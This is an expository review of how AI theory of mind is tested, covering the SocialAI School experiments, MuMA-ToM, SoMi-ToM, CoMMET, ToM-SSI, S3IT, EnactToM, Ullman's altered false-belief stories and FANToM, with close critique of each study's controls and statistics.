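The pointing study follows a game that psychologists played with one-year-olds, described in Kovač's doctoral thesis, *Building, evaluating and understanding socio-cultural AI* (2025). An adult shows the child a toy, hides it in one of two boxes without revealing which, and then points to one. The child takes this to mean that the toy is in that box. Pointing has no fixed meaning. If two people are looking for a ball and one points at a cupboard, the other has to work out that the cupboard is a place to look. Tomasello calls this a recursive inference, because it concerns what one person intends the other to think.

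An agent that understood pointing in this way should be able to follow it to a kind of object that nobody had pointed at before. After training with five other kinds of object, the agent followed pointing to the correct door only 45.2% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. Not knowing how to open a door can't explain this, because its asocial practice had included a lone door.

That practice may also have contributed to the failure. In every practice room with a door, the best strategy was to open it without consulting anyone. An agent that carried this habit into the test would choose the correct door about half the time, even if it would have followed pointing to some other new object. Practice without the peer, but with two doors and a lamp over the correct one, would have taught the agent that it had to choose between doors.

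The missing ability also may not be social. Kovač and colleagues describe it as combinatorial generalization, the ability to combine things learned separately, and neural networks can struggle with this even when no other character is involved. The group could have tested this by replacing the peer with an arrow on the floor. If the agent learned to follow the arrow to boxes and levers but not to doors, its trouble with the pointing peer would be weak evidence of how it understands people. If it followed the arrow everywhere, the case for a social failure would be much stronger.

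The experiments with spoken cues ended the same way. An agent that had learned what to do when the peer said "red" beside two boxes could not use the word with two doors, and the agent trained on "Cold" to "Hot" also failed on doors. The three tests might agree because of doors, since all of them held back doors and gave the agent the same solitary practice with them. Their agreement may therefore not be the kind that Campbell and Fiske wanted, in which several tests reveal one weakness. Holding back levers instead would be a useful check and would take a small change to the tree.

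### Learning the partner's role

The 2021 environment Help tested whether an agent could take over its partner's role without practice. For the School, the group measured how fast the agent learns the new role. This followed a 2012 experiment by Fletcher, Warneken and Tomasello in which children, but not apes, learned a task faster after swapping roles. As Kovač describes the experiment, one participant pushed a ball into an apparatus and the other redirected it with a finger, so that marbles came out for both. Three successes in a row counted as mastering the task.

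The School's version is called MarblePass. A fence that the players can see over divides the room. The player in role A pushes a marble to the right side, where the player in role B pushes it into a generator that produces an apple for each of them. The agent first learned role B with a scripted partner. The group then trained it in role A and recorded how quickly it improved.

An untrained group is a reasonable control in experiments with children and apes, who can already push things, but a reinforcement-learning agent starts with no skills. While it practises role B, it also learns to turn, walk, push a marble and eat an apple. These skills would give it a head start in role A over an untrained agent even if it had ignored its partner. The control agent therefore practised the asocial version of role B, in which the marble is already on the right-hand side and there is no partner. It learned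 how marbles and generators work but nothing about the collaboration. If the experimental agent then learned role A faster, the difference would have to come from what it had learned with its partner.

The agent trained in role B learned role A slightly more slowly than the control. Kovač and colleagues think this is because role B teaches the agent to wait for the marble to arrive. The control agent pushes its marble at once, as a player in role A does, so from the agent's point of view the control task is closer to role A. One caption in the paper is almost certainly missing a "not". It reads that the agents "do exhibit role reversal capabilities", but the same sentence adds that they were no faster than the control, and Kovač and colleagues conclude in the main text that the agents learned nothing useful about the partner's role.

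If that explanation is right, the control wasn't quite neutral. The experimental agent might have learned a little about role A by watching its partner, but the habit of waiting might have cancelled out the benefit. A better control would make the agent wait for a marble without a partner, perhaps with a conveyor belt that delivers it after a few steps.

A second experiment partly deals with this. The group added both roles of six other collaborative tasks to each agent's training, for a total of 13 environments each. In one of these tasks, one player pulls a lever to open a door and the other goes through it. Both agents now had practice at going first and at waiting, and the difference between them disappeared. The agent with a partner in MarblePass still had no advantage, which is better evidence that it had learned nothing useful about the other role. It also suggests that playing both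 sides of six tasks had not taught it to pay attention to what its partner was doing in the seventh.

### Help that the peer later withdraws

Bruner's example of scaffolding is an adult helping a child build a pyramid from blocks. At first the adult connects blocks to interest the child, then hands blocks to the child, then only makes suggestions, and eventually the child builds the pyramid alone.

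Kovač and colleagues tested whether this would help an agent learn a longer format. In the test rooms, the agent had to say "Help, please" while making eye contact before the peer would start calling out "Cold" or "Hot". A PPO agent with no exploration bonus, trained only in these rooms, never learned to solve them. The group then trained one agent in rooms with all four kinds of introduction, including no introduction, before moving it to the test rooms. A second agent also trained in rooms where the peer fetched the apple. In the easiest of these, the agent only had to walk over and eat it. Both agents learned to solve the test rooms, and the second did so sooner. Six problems with four introductions each should make 24 training rooms for the first agent and 48 for the second, although the paper gives 18 and 36.

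This process is simpler than Bruner's. The adult in his example keeps watching the child and gradually adjusts the help, whereas the program mixed easy and hard rooms and removed all the easy ones once the agent reached a set success rate. The agent still learned the routine. In a separate experiment with the same introduction, an agent given an exploration bonus reached 97.9% success without any change to the rooms. As in 2021, the unaided agent's network was capable of learning the routine, and its failure came from how it was trained.

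### Attention, imitation and gaze

To test for the shared awareness that joint attention requires, Kovač and colleagues had the peer name one of the two colours at random before the agent introduced itself, and the correct colour afterwards. The agent was supposed to ignore the first remark, which the peer had not addressed to anyone, and act on the second. It never mastered this. They attribute this to the random colour being right half the time, which rewards an agent for following it.

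Success would also have been hard to interpret, because an agent could make eye contact and then go by the latest colour it had heard, without any notion of what the peer was aware of. Telling the two remarks apart is necessary but not sufficient for the joint attention that Tomasello describes.

The imitation study shows that an agent can score well without imitating. The peer demonstrated how to use an object, for example by pushing it or switching it on, then ate the apple and put everything back. The agent could then use the object itself, but using it the wrong way blocked the object for the rest of the episode. One version of the agent easily solved the five training problems by learning through trial and error how each object worked, ignoring the peer. The researchers could tell because they also recorded how often the agent completed its introduction, which it had to do before the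 peer would give a demonstration. Another version, with a larger exploration bonus, introduced itself reliably but focused so much on the peer that it failed to get the apple.

Neither agent could use a door, which this time they had never practised with. Leaving out the practice was correct here, because the experiment tested whether they could learn an object's use from the demonstration alone. The training scores alone would have made the agent that ignored the peer look like the best imitator.

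The study of gaze has the most informative controls. In an adversarial room, the apple is in plain sight, but the agent earns a reward for eating it only when the peer can't see. Some rooms also contain obstacles that block the peer's view. The group compared the ordinary agent with one that could not see the peer and with one in a room without a peer. The first comparison shows how well an agent can do without social information, for instance by eating the apple whenever an obstacle is nearby. The second gives an upper bound on performance, since an agent with no peer in the room can eat the apple at any time.

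The ordinary agent beat the agent that could not see the peer, so it was using the peer's position and gaze, but it fell short of the ceiling set by the agent in the empty room. Kovač and colleagues conclude that it partly infers what the peer sees. That seems right, although the ceiling is a little too high. Even an agent that knew exactly what the peer could see would sometimes have to wait for the peer to turn away, which the agent in the empty room never has to do. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from waiting rather than from a lack of skill.

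### Twenty episodes with GPT-4

The School can also describe its rooms in words, so a language model can act in them. At each step the model reads a few worked examples, the last three observations and actions, and a prompt for its next action. An observation might describe a closed blue box two steps ahead and one to the left. The program searches the model's reply for one of four actions, such as "turn left", and if it finds none, the agent does nothing for that step. The GPT models could produce only three tokens (pieces of words) per reply, which left them no room to reason before acting.

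In an asocial room with one box, GPT-4 got the apple in all ten episodes. In a room with two boxes, where the peer named the colour of the correct one, it succeeded in 75% of 20 episodes. None of the other five models got above 25%. Kovač and colleagues then tested GPT-4 in the same two-box room with different worked examples. In these examples, the peer named the colours of levers, switches and other objects, and boxes appeared only one at a time and without a peer. GPT-4 scored 55% on this test, which is the text version of the pointing study with boxes in place of doors. The researchers took the 75% as a sign that the model was using the peer's cue and the 55% as a sign that it was picking a box at random.

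Twenty episodes can support the first of these conclusions, but only just. A model that ignored the peer and always opened one of the boxes would be right half the time. The probability that it would succeed at least 15 times out of 20 is

P(X ≥ 15) = [C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2^20 = 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.02,

where C(20,k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes out of 20. So guessing is an unlikely explanation. How well the model uses the cue is much less certain, since 15 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 51% to 91% (a 95% confidence interval).

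The second conclusion depends on an unreliable difference, 15 successes against 11. If GPT-4 were equally good in both conditions, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in three, according to Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples. The interval for 11 out of 20 runs from about 32% to 77%, so it includes both guessing and the 75% from the familiar condition. If the true rates were 75% and 55%, the experiment would have needed about 90 episodes in each condition for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. Kovač and colleagues acknowledged that firmer conclusions would take more detailed experiments, and wrote that they only meant to show how to study language models with the tool.

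Also, a model that ignores the peer would be expected to score 50% only if it always reached a box within the limit of 15 steps. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, opened the lone box every time but scored only 15% with two boxes and a peer. Opening one of the two boxes at random every time would have scored about 50%, so the model may often have failed to reach either box, or opened the wrong one more often than not. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Kovač and colleagues argued that scores below 50% meant that none of the models could use the peer's cue. But a model that understood the cue and kept running out of time would also score below 50%. Counting wrong boxes and time-outs separately would settle this, much as the record of introductions did in the imitation study.

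The wording and content of the prompt matter too. The workshop version of the paper used different worked examples, and for the lone box it also showed the model the whole episode so far. With that prompt, a small open model called bloom-560m opened the lone box in 15 of 20 episodes. In the longer version of the paper, it opened the box in only one of ten. The samples are small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large drop. The room had no social element in either version, so changing the prompt and time limit was enough to make the model fail much more often.

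In his 2025 thesis, Kovač tested a newer model, GPT-4.1, in the School. Its behaviour was partly consistent with correctly inferring the social cue, but a gap in performance remained, and its size seemed to depend on the problem. A model that understood what the peer meant should do about as well with one kind of object as with another. The variation could come from the social inference, which might be harder with unfamiliar objects, or from the objects themselves, since opening a box takes fewer steps than pulling a lever and then walking through the door it opens. Also running the asocial version of each problem would help to distinguish these explanations.

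## MuMA-ToM and SoMi-ToM: social reasoning from video, text and action

In the SocialAI School, Kovač and colleagues gave language models a few lines of text describing a small room. Other groups have since given models richer input, such as video of characters moving around a house and screenshots from a game, and asked what the characters believe and want. This is closer to ordinary life, where people rarely get a written summary of what everyone is doing, but it also makes errors harder to interpret. A model that misjudges a character's motives may be poor at theory of mind, or it may have failed to see what the character was holding.

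### A household in video and text

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) splits the evidence between video and text so that a model has to combine them. It uses VirtualHome, a household simulator, to generate 225 short interactions between two characters. One character may want to help the other, hinder it, or do something unrelated. In 150 interactions the characters talk, and the model receives their conversation as text and their movements as video. In the other 75 nobody speaks, so the text describes part of the event and the video shows the rest. The videos average about 36 seconds.

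MuMA-ToM has 900 questions with three options each, divided equally among three topics. Belief questions ask where a character thinks an object is. Social-goal questions ask whether a character is helping, hindering or indifferent. The rest ask what one character believes about the other's goal, such as where Sarah thinks David wants his book. The same behaviour often fits several combinations of these mental states, so the questions state an assumption about one of them and ask about another.

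One item includes a conversation in which Kevin is looking for a magazine and Jessica tells him to try the cabinet in the bedroom. The video shows Kevin going to the cabinet and finding no magazine. Given that Jessica knows what is in the cabinet, the model must decide whether she is trying to help Kevin, trying to hinder him, or indifferent to his goal. The correct answer is that she is trying to hinder him, since she sent him somewhere she knew the magazine wasn't.

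Answering this item requires the video, the conversation and the assumption about what Jessica knows. Without the video, the magazine might be in the cabinet and Jessica would seem helpful. Without the conversation, we would see only a man opening a cabinet. Without the assumption, Jessica might have made an honest mistake.

Other items depend less on combining the two channels. In one, John asks where the beer is, Mary says it's on the coffee table, and the video shows him finding it there. The question assumes that Mary was trying to hinder John and asks where she is least likely to have believed the beer was. The answer is the coffee table, because to mislead him she would name a place where she thought the beer wasn't. This follows from the conversation alone, so the answer would be the same if the video showed an empty table. A model could also get it right by choosing whichever place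 Mary named. The same rule would work if the question assumed that Mary was helping and asked where she most likely believed the beer was.

The item about David's book has a bigger problem, which is that a reader could choose the correct answer without seeing the text or the video. Sarah moves the book from a desk to the coffee table, and the correct answer is that she thought David wanted it there and was trying to help. The other two options make no sense. In one, Sarah helps David by moving the book away from where she thinks he wants it, and in the other, she hinders him by moving it to where she thinks he wants it.

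Testing the models on the text alone, the video alone and the questions alone would show how often such shortcuts work. Shi and colleagues' results table includes none of these tests, so it's hard to say how much of a score depends on combining the channels.

### The same model with and without a method around it

Eighteen people answered a sample of 90 questions and averaged 93.5% correct, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. The table shows their results beside those of three general models and two systems, LIMP and PIP-ToM, that each combine a general model with an added method.

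| | All questions | Belief | Social goal | Belief about the other's goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.5% | 98.9% | 94.4% | 87.1% |
| PIP-ToM (using GPT-4o) | 92.6% | 96.7% | 84.3% | 96.7% |
| LIMP (using GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 76.6% | 93.4% | 67.7% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56.4% | 78.9% | 43.9% | 46.9% |
| Llava 1.6 34B | 52.8% | 93.6% | 37.2% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 67.9% | 39.6% | 44.4% |

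Llava 1.6 34B, an open model, scored close to people on belief questions but below chance on questions about beliefs about goals. It may have been choosing the place the speaker named, a strategy that wouldn't help with the other two types of question.

On social goals, the eight general models that Shi and colleagues tested scored between 33.0% and 45.6%. These scores are very low, because the correct answers were balanced between helpful and obstructive behaviour, and a model that always assumed the character was helping would be right roughly half the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro's answer to one item fits that assumption. Jessica sends Michael to a fridge that she knows has no beer in it, and the answer described her as helping because she had answered his question.

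LIMP, which Shi and colleagues built themselves, avoids asking a model directly what somebody is up to. It uses Gemini 1.5 Pro to list the actions in the video, and GPT-4o to merge them with the text and turn each answer option into a hypothesis H about the character's mental states. GPT-4o then estimates how likely each action and remark would be if H were true, and LIMP combines the estimates by Bayes' rule:

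P(H | behaviour) ∝ P(H) × the product over all steps of P(action | past, H) × P(remark | past, H).

Suppose GPT-4o estimates that Jessica, knowing there is no magazine in the cabinet, would send Kevin there with probability 0.60 if she wanted to hinder him, 0.15 if she were indifferent and 0.05 if she wanted to help. If the three hypotheses are equally likely at first and the rest of her behaviour fits them equally well, the probability that she wants to hinder him is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15 + 0.05), or 75%. The method works because models are better at producing a lie for a character who wants to mislead someone than at recognising a lie when they read one.

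Later systems have improved on this. *AutoToM* (2025), which automatically identifies the mental states a question involves, reached 81.4%. The newest result is from October 2026, when *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduced PIP-ToM. This system keeps a separate record of what each character has seen, done and heard. It also rewrites each answer option as a structured claim about a particular mental state, so that it can match the claim with suitable evidence. Without these structured claims, accuracy on social goals fell from 84.3% to 67.7%.

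PIP-ToM's 92.6% is almost the human score, yet it runs on GPT-4o, which scored 50.6% by itself. Much of what might count as theory of mind is in the method, because its designers supplied the idea that each character has its own knowledge and that a remark can reveal the speaker's intention without being true. The score is therefore good evidence about the whole system, but weak evidence about how GPT-4o would reason about Jessica and Kevin without that help.

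### Counting planks in Minecraft

*SoMi-ToM* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools and other objects. Three characters, Jack, Jane and John, must make something together, such as two boats. Each character is controlled by a vision-language model, which takes in pictures as well as text. In 15 of the 35 tasks, Jane secretly tries to slow the others down.

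SoMi-ToM has 1,225 questions based on recordings of these tasks, again with three options each. For 1,050 of them, the tested model takes the place of one character partway through a task and judges what materials or tools someone has. It receives the dialogue so far, the game's messages about its own actions, the crafting rules and a few first-person screenshots. For the other 175, the model is given a subtitled video of the whole task, averaging over four minutes, and identifies what the characters were trying to make, who crafted a certain item first, or what one of the characters did.

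People scored 90.0% on the first-person questions and 93.3% on the third-person ones. GPT-4o had the best scores among the models when it reasoned step by step, with 59.5% and 82.9%. Qwen2.5-VL correctly identified the group's goal in all 35 videos. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap between models and people may have narrowed considerably since.

The first-person questions mostly involve keeping count. One log makes four planks, so a character who turns three logs into planks has twelve. If she then uses four to make a crafting table, she has eight left, but models often still answered twelve. They made this kind of mistake about their own materials as well as other characters', and it would be odd to call it a failure of theory of mind. Fan and colleagues call questions about the model's own materials "self-ToM reasoning" because they ask what the character believes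 it has. But three experts set the correct answers using the game's record of what each character really had. To that extent, a correct belief is just a correct count, and the questions can't show whether a model would recognise a false belief.

Questions about the other characters require more social reasoning, because the game's messages about an action go only to the character who performed it. To know what Jack has, Jane must infer it from what he says and does, and distinguish what he plans to do from what he has done. In one example, a character says he will collect three logs and later mentions that he has two. Models tended to rely on the announcement. GPT-4o scored 70.3% on questions about itself and 54.1% on questions about others, while people scored 91.9% and 89.0%. So the dialogue usually contained enough information, but the models used it poorly.

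The two sets of questions differ in more than viewpoint, so the results don't show that models understand events better from outside than from within. Naming the group's goal after watching it build two boats is much easier than working out how many planks Jack has left. Fan and colleagues would need to ask the same questions from both viewpoints to measure the effect of viewpoint. It's also a pity that they never ask whether somebody is obstructing the team, because Jane's sabotage is the most social thing that happens in the game.

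### More mental states and larger groups

*CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers seven kinds of mental state, including emotions, desires and the meaning behind sarcasm, and also tests moral judgement. Its 591 illustrated stories are based on a test for children and come with 1,976 questions. The model receives each story in parts, answers in its own words and often gets feedback before the next part. Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the answers, and a story counts as correct only if every answer in it is. On stories where the text contains everything needed, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 92.5%, GPT-5.4 scored 88.0%, and people who answered a subset scored 81.0%. On stories that also require the pictures, the scores were 62.5%, 53.7% and 52.0%. People's scores fell by 29 points and Claude's by 30, so the drop may not be due to a weakness in the models' vision. The stories that need pictures may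 just be harder, or their pictures less clear. Scoring whole stories also understates how well people answer individual questions. With an average of 3.34 questions per story, someone who answered each question correctly 82% of the time would get only about 52% of stories right, if errors were independent.

*ToM-SSI* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling, 2025) raises the number of characters to four. Each character stands on a grid and knows some of four pieces of information, and only those in neighbouring squares can hear what it says. Some characters want to share what they know, some want to keep others ignorant, and some want to tell one person but not another. The model must answer three questions about each scene: who perceived what, what one character believes as a result, and what that character will do next. The benchmark has 6,000 questions across five tasks. People got all three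 questions about a scene right between 73% and 85% of the time, depending on the task. When the grid was an image, models generally scored below 30%, and o4-mini had the best average, at about 19%. When the grid was text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about 50%.

### Watching and acting

"Multimodal" has a different meaning here than in SocialAI, where intertwined multimodality required the agent to choose when to speak, look or move. In the four benchmarks above, the model makes none of these choices and only answers a question about what the camera recorded. If it can't tell whether Kevin found the magazine, it can't walk over to the cabinet or ask him. A model could score 100% on MuMA-ToM and still fail to ask for directions in a room with four doors.

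*S3IT* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests something closer to the older skill. The agent has to seat a group of guests in a simulated 3D house. A guest may want to see the television, sit near a classmate and avoid a colleague after an argument at work. The agent learns these preferences by talking to the guests, who are controlled by language models, and explores the house to see what each chair is near. It then proposes a seating plan, which it can revise, and the simulator checks the plan against each guest's preferences.

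The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 47.8 out of 100 on the 70 test problems, and GPT-5 scored 42.7. Three people tried ten of the problems and averaged 84.7, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.4 on the same ten. The scoring formula gives little credit for partial success. Satisfying half of the wishes in a category earns only about 7% of the available credit, so a score of 47.8 doesn't mean that the model satisfied about half of the guests' wishes.

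On the ten shared problems, most of Gemini's shortfall came from wishes about where in the room to sit, on which it scored 36.3 and people scored 90.6. It did better on wishes about who to sit with, scoring 51.0 to people's 77.9, and avoided seating enemies together about as well as people did, scoring 89.3 to their 89.8.

But in S3IT's standard procedure, the agent still follows a fixed order, interviewing the guests, then exploring the house, then deciding on the seats. It chooses where to look and when to stop, but it never has to decide whether to talk or to look. Embodied question answering, which Kovač and colleagues contrasted with intertwined multimodality in 2021, also had a fixed order. A harder version of S3IT could let the agent notice a draughty chair and go back to ask a guest whether she minds the cold.

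*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the order up to the agents. Several agents share a 3D house, and each has private information. Some can't enter certain rooms, and some can send only a few messages. If one agent puts a bowl on a table and another has to confirm that it's there, the first must realise that its partner hasn't seen the bowl and decide whether to use a message to say so. At the end, the agents answer questions about what their partners know, so the benchmark compares acting on a belief with reporting it.

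In May 2026, Juneja and colleagues published results from two sets of tasks. On the harder set, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts. Averaged over single attempts, GPT-5.4 succeeded 3.3% of the time but correctly answered 44.2% of the questions about its partners' knowledge. Gemini-Pro succeeded 6.7% of the time and correctly answered 63.3% of the questions. The researchers concluded that models can report what a partner knows but can't reliably use it.

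On the easier set, however, Gemini-Pro was better at acting than at reporting. It completed 39.2% of its attempts but answered only 27.5% of the questions correctly. Reporting may be easier on the harder tasks because a failed attempt leaves less to keep track of. If nobody opened the fridge, for example, it's easy to say what state a partner thinks it is in. The way the group produced the tasks also partly explains the very low success rate on the harder set. The group showed a task-writing program examples, and current models had failed 90% of those used for the harder tasks, compared with 80% for the easier ones. The difference between acting and reporting is real on these tasks, but its size and even its direction depend on which tasks the group selected.

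### Telling a perception error from a theory-of-mind error

The simplest way to check why a model answered a question about a video wrongly is to replace the video with a correct description and ask again. If the model now answers correctly, it had probably misread the scene, but if it is still wrong, visual perception wasn't the only problem. Several of these groups tried this and got very different results.

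| Test | Model | From its own view of the scene | With a correct description |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuMA-ToM, all questions | GPT-4o | 50.6% | 53.2% |
| ToM-SSI, who heard a remark | GPT-4o | 14.2% | 98.0% |
| ToM-SSI, what a listener now believes | GPT-4o | 35.5% | 98.8% |
| ToM-SSI, whom the listener will approach | GPT-4o | 26.2% | 41.2% |
| S3IT, overall score out of 100 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.8 | 74.8 |
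| S3IT, overall score out of 100 | o3 | 43.1 | 79.8 |

(The figures for ToM-SSI come from one of its five tasks.)

In MuMA-ToM, giving GPT-4o a correct list of actions improved its score by only 2.6 points, a difference that chance could easily produce. This suggests that GPT-4o's main difficulty was working out what the actions meant, although Shi and colleagues, who ran the experiment, thought that errors in recognising actions probably contributed a lot to the models' poor results.

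S3IT gave nearly the opposite result. With correct information about the house, o3 came within five points of the human score, though that score was based on only ten of the problems. Its score for preferences about whom to sit with also rose, from 53.8 to 75.0, because an agent that knows who wants to sit together still has to know which chairs are next to each other. Without that information, S3IT mainly tests spatial ability, so o3's score of 43.1 should not be read as a measure of its social skill.

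In the ToM-SSI rows, GPT-4o has both problems. It was right only 14.2% of the time about who could hear a remark. Guessing between the two possible answers would be right about half the time, so GPT-4o was consistently misreading the grid. Bortoletto and colleagues found that it often made up a coordinate system and then put the characters in the wrong squares. The text version fixed this and its answers to the questions about beliefs, but it still chose the right person to approach only 41.2% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing among three.

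Even this last result may not be purely a failure of theory of mind, because a model could answer wrongly by weighing a character's two goals, learning and sharing information, differently. The correct answer depends on a formula that adds the number of pieces of information she could learn from somebody to the number she could share with them. Suppose a designer lacks one piece that two colleagues both have. She could share two pieces with the first colleague, for a total of 3, but only one with the second, for a total of 2, so she should approach the first, who knows less. A model that picks the second has still understood what she wants to find out. People agreed with the formula 85% of the time on this task, so it isn't unreasonable.

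Very low scores can also come from formatting failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below 15% on every type of question in ToM-SSI, even when the grid was given as text. That is well below chance, and smaller and older models did far better, so Gemini may often have failed to answer in the required format.

A correct description is an imperfect control because whoever writes it does some of the reasoning. Somebody who writes that Michael opened the microwave and took nothing out has already picked the important detail from half a minute of video. In S3IT, the correct information includes how each seat relates to the things around it, so the model has less spatial reasoning to do as well as no need to interpret images. An improvement therefore shows that the model had difficulty with a step before the social question, but that step may not have been vision.

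Asking about the facts separately also helps. In one of the original children's stories behind CoMMET, a girl asks her father for the big cookie, but from where he stands he can see only the small and medium ones. He packs the medium one, thinking it's the biggest. Most models, including GPT-5.4, predicted that he would pack the largest. They may have failed to detect that his view was blocked, or detected it but not used it in their prediction. Asking which cookies are in the picture, and then which ones the father can see, would help separate these explanations.

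Liao and colleagues ran this check using written records of events, so that vision couldn't interfere. They took 50 stories in which someone moves an object, and varied whether a particular character saw the move. Their system always had the object's true location. Without a separate store of what each character had witnessed, it was right about the character's belief only 22% of the time after an unseen move, because it tended to attribute its own information to the character. With the separate stores, it was right 99% of the time.

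## FANToM and Decrypto: theory of mind in questions and in play

In one ToM-SSI task, GPT-4o answered questions about beliefs almost perfectly when it had the scene in words instead of a picture. Text removes the risk of misreading an image, but the huge amount of text that language models learn from probably includes the classic tests of theory of mind and discussions of the right answers.

### Popcorn in a chocolate bag

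In the unexpected-contents task, a classic test of theory of mind, a container holds something surprising. In one version, Sam finds a bag full of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. In early 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave this story to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. It completed "She believes that the bag is full of" with "chocolate" at a probability of 99%, but correctly predicted that Sam would find popcorn if she opened the bag. Kosinski compared its performance on such tasks to that of nine-year-olds, and suggested that theory of mind may have emerged in language models without anyone building it in.

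In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to this story and to a version of the Sally-Anne task. In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves it to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket. But it gave the old answer even after each of the following changes, when the character should know the truth or at least have no reason to believe the old answer.

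| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam it holds popcorn, and she believes her friend | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Sam believes it holds chocolate | 87% |
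| The cat's containers are transparent | John thinks the cat is in the first one | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | John thinks the cat is on the basket | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | John thinks the cat is in the basket | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Mark thinks the cat is in the basket | 99% |

The last change is the most informative because it adds almost nothing to the story. Mark put the cat in the box, so he should think it's there. Ullman suggested that a model exposed to many Sally-Anne stories could learn to answer with the place where the object isn't, and then do this for any character.

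Other details also point to a shallow pattern. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 leaned towards "popcorn" when completing a sentence about what Sam loves eating. In an earlier version of the paper, it had leaned towards "chocolate", apparently because Ullman had accidentally typed an extra space between two sentences.

Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than an average score. Suppose a machine gets a hundred problems like 3 × 7 right but can't do 213 × 261. Its score is 99%, but the one failure suggests that it memorised answers instead of learning to multiply.

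We can't tell from the altered stories which ability GPT-3.5 was missing. Hu and colleagues, including Ullman himself, pointed out two years later that people also do worse on them, though not as badly as the models. To answer the transparent bag story correctly, a reader has to know what transparency implies as well as what Sam believes. Written stories also contain hints that a puppet show would not. If the narrator mentions that Sam reads the label, a reader may assume that the label matters. The story about the phone call even ends by stating that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which contradicts the call. A model that answered "basket" may have been following that sentence.

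Success is just as hard to interpret. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look for her fork in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens. The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes later work in which GPT-4 matched people on false-belief tasks, but notes that GPT-4's training data probably included those tasks. Models that passed the standard version of a second-order Sally-Anne test, which asks what one character believes about another's belief, did not always pass reworded versions. Ullman chose not to publish a program for generating altered stories because developers could train a model on its output. In a footnote, he apologised for probably having contributed to this problem already.

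### Who knows about Linda's dog?

In *FANToM*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) used conversations to try to avoid both memorised stories and the narrator's hints. They had a language model write 256 conversations between people who have just met and are chatting about pets, retirement or exercise. Sometimes one person leaves to fetch a coffee or take a call, and the others keep talking. In one example, Linda tells David and Sally that she has a golden retriever while Kailey is away, and nobody mentions the breed again after Kailey returns.

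The tested model reads the whole conversation, so it knows the breed. It then has to answer several linked questions:

- What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? (She doesn't know.) The model answers once in its own words and once by choosing between two options.
- Who knows the correct answer to the question "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" (Linda, David and Sally.) The model gives a list, and then a yes or no for each person.
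- Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? The answer is the same, and the model again gives a list and then a yes or no for each person.

All of these questions depend on working out who was there when Linda mentioned the breed. A model that chooses "Kailey does not know" and then lists Kailey among the people who know has contradicted itself. Kim and colleagues call success on only some of the linked questions "illusory" theory of mind, and their strictest scores give credit for a set of questions only if every answer is right. The version they use to compare models with people leaves out the free-response question.

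As with CoMMET's whole stories, getting every question in a set right is much harder than scoring well on average if errors are independent. A model that gets 90% of answers right would then get all ten questions in a set right only 35% of the time. But if the model draws all its answers from one accurate picture of who heard what, extra questions barely lower its chance of getting the whole set right.

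| | People | GPT-4 (June 2023) | GPT-4, reasoning step by step | Flan-T5-XL, trained on FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the person believe? (two options) | 93.8% | 73.3% | 80.6% | 93.4% |
| Who can answer the question? (list and yes/no) | 90.6% | 28.6% | 40.2% | 55.9% |
| Who knows the fact? (list and yes/no) | 90.6% | 29.0% | 57.7% | 54.4% |
| Whole set correct | 87.5% | 12.3% | 26.6% | 53.7% |

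The human scores come from 11 students who answered 32 sets in total. They got the belief question wrong in two sets and each of the list questions wrong in three, but only four sets contained any mistake. Their errors fell in the same conversations, as would happen if they occasionally misread who was present and based all their answers on that. GPT-4's whole-set score was less than half its score on any one kind of question, so its errors were much more scattered.

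The comparison slightly favours people because Kim and colleagues asked only the models the yes-or-no questions, which averaged more than seven per set. For people, these questions would have repeated what was in their lists.

A model could also get the belief question right without tracking what anybody knows, by learning always to choose the less informed option, since the correct option leaves out whatever the absent person missed. Kim and colleagues designed the wrong option to share more words with the conversation, which catches a model that matches words but not one that uses this shortcut. The shortcut may partly explain why Flan-T5-XL, a small open model, matched people on the question after training. The lists are a useful check because somebody always knows the answer.

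Some results don't fit theory of mind very well. Most models, including GPT-4, did slightly better on second-order beliefs than on first-order ones, although second-order reasoning should be harder. GPT-4's whole-set score fell from 12.3% to 4.5% when it had to read the entire conversation instead of just the relevant part, because it also had to find the right passage.

### FANToM in 2026

Models have improved much since then. In a 2026 retest on a sample of 174 question sets, GPT-5.5 got 67.4% of the sets completely right, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%. The sample kept the original mix of conversation lengths and types of belief, but a small language model, GPT-5.4 nano, graded the answers instead of the older word-matching rules. In 2023, the best score for a model answering directly was 12.3%, while GPT-4 scored 26.6% with step-by-step reasoning.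 GPT-4's score is probably the fairer comparison, since current models usually reason before they answer.

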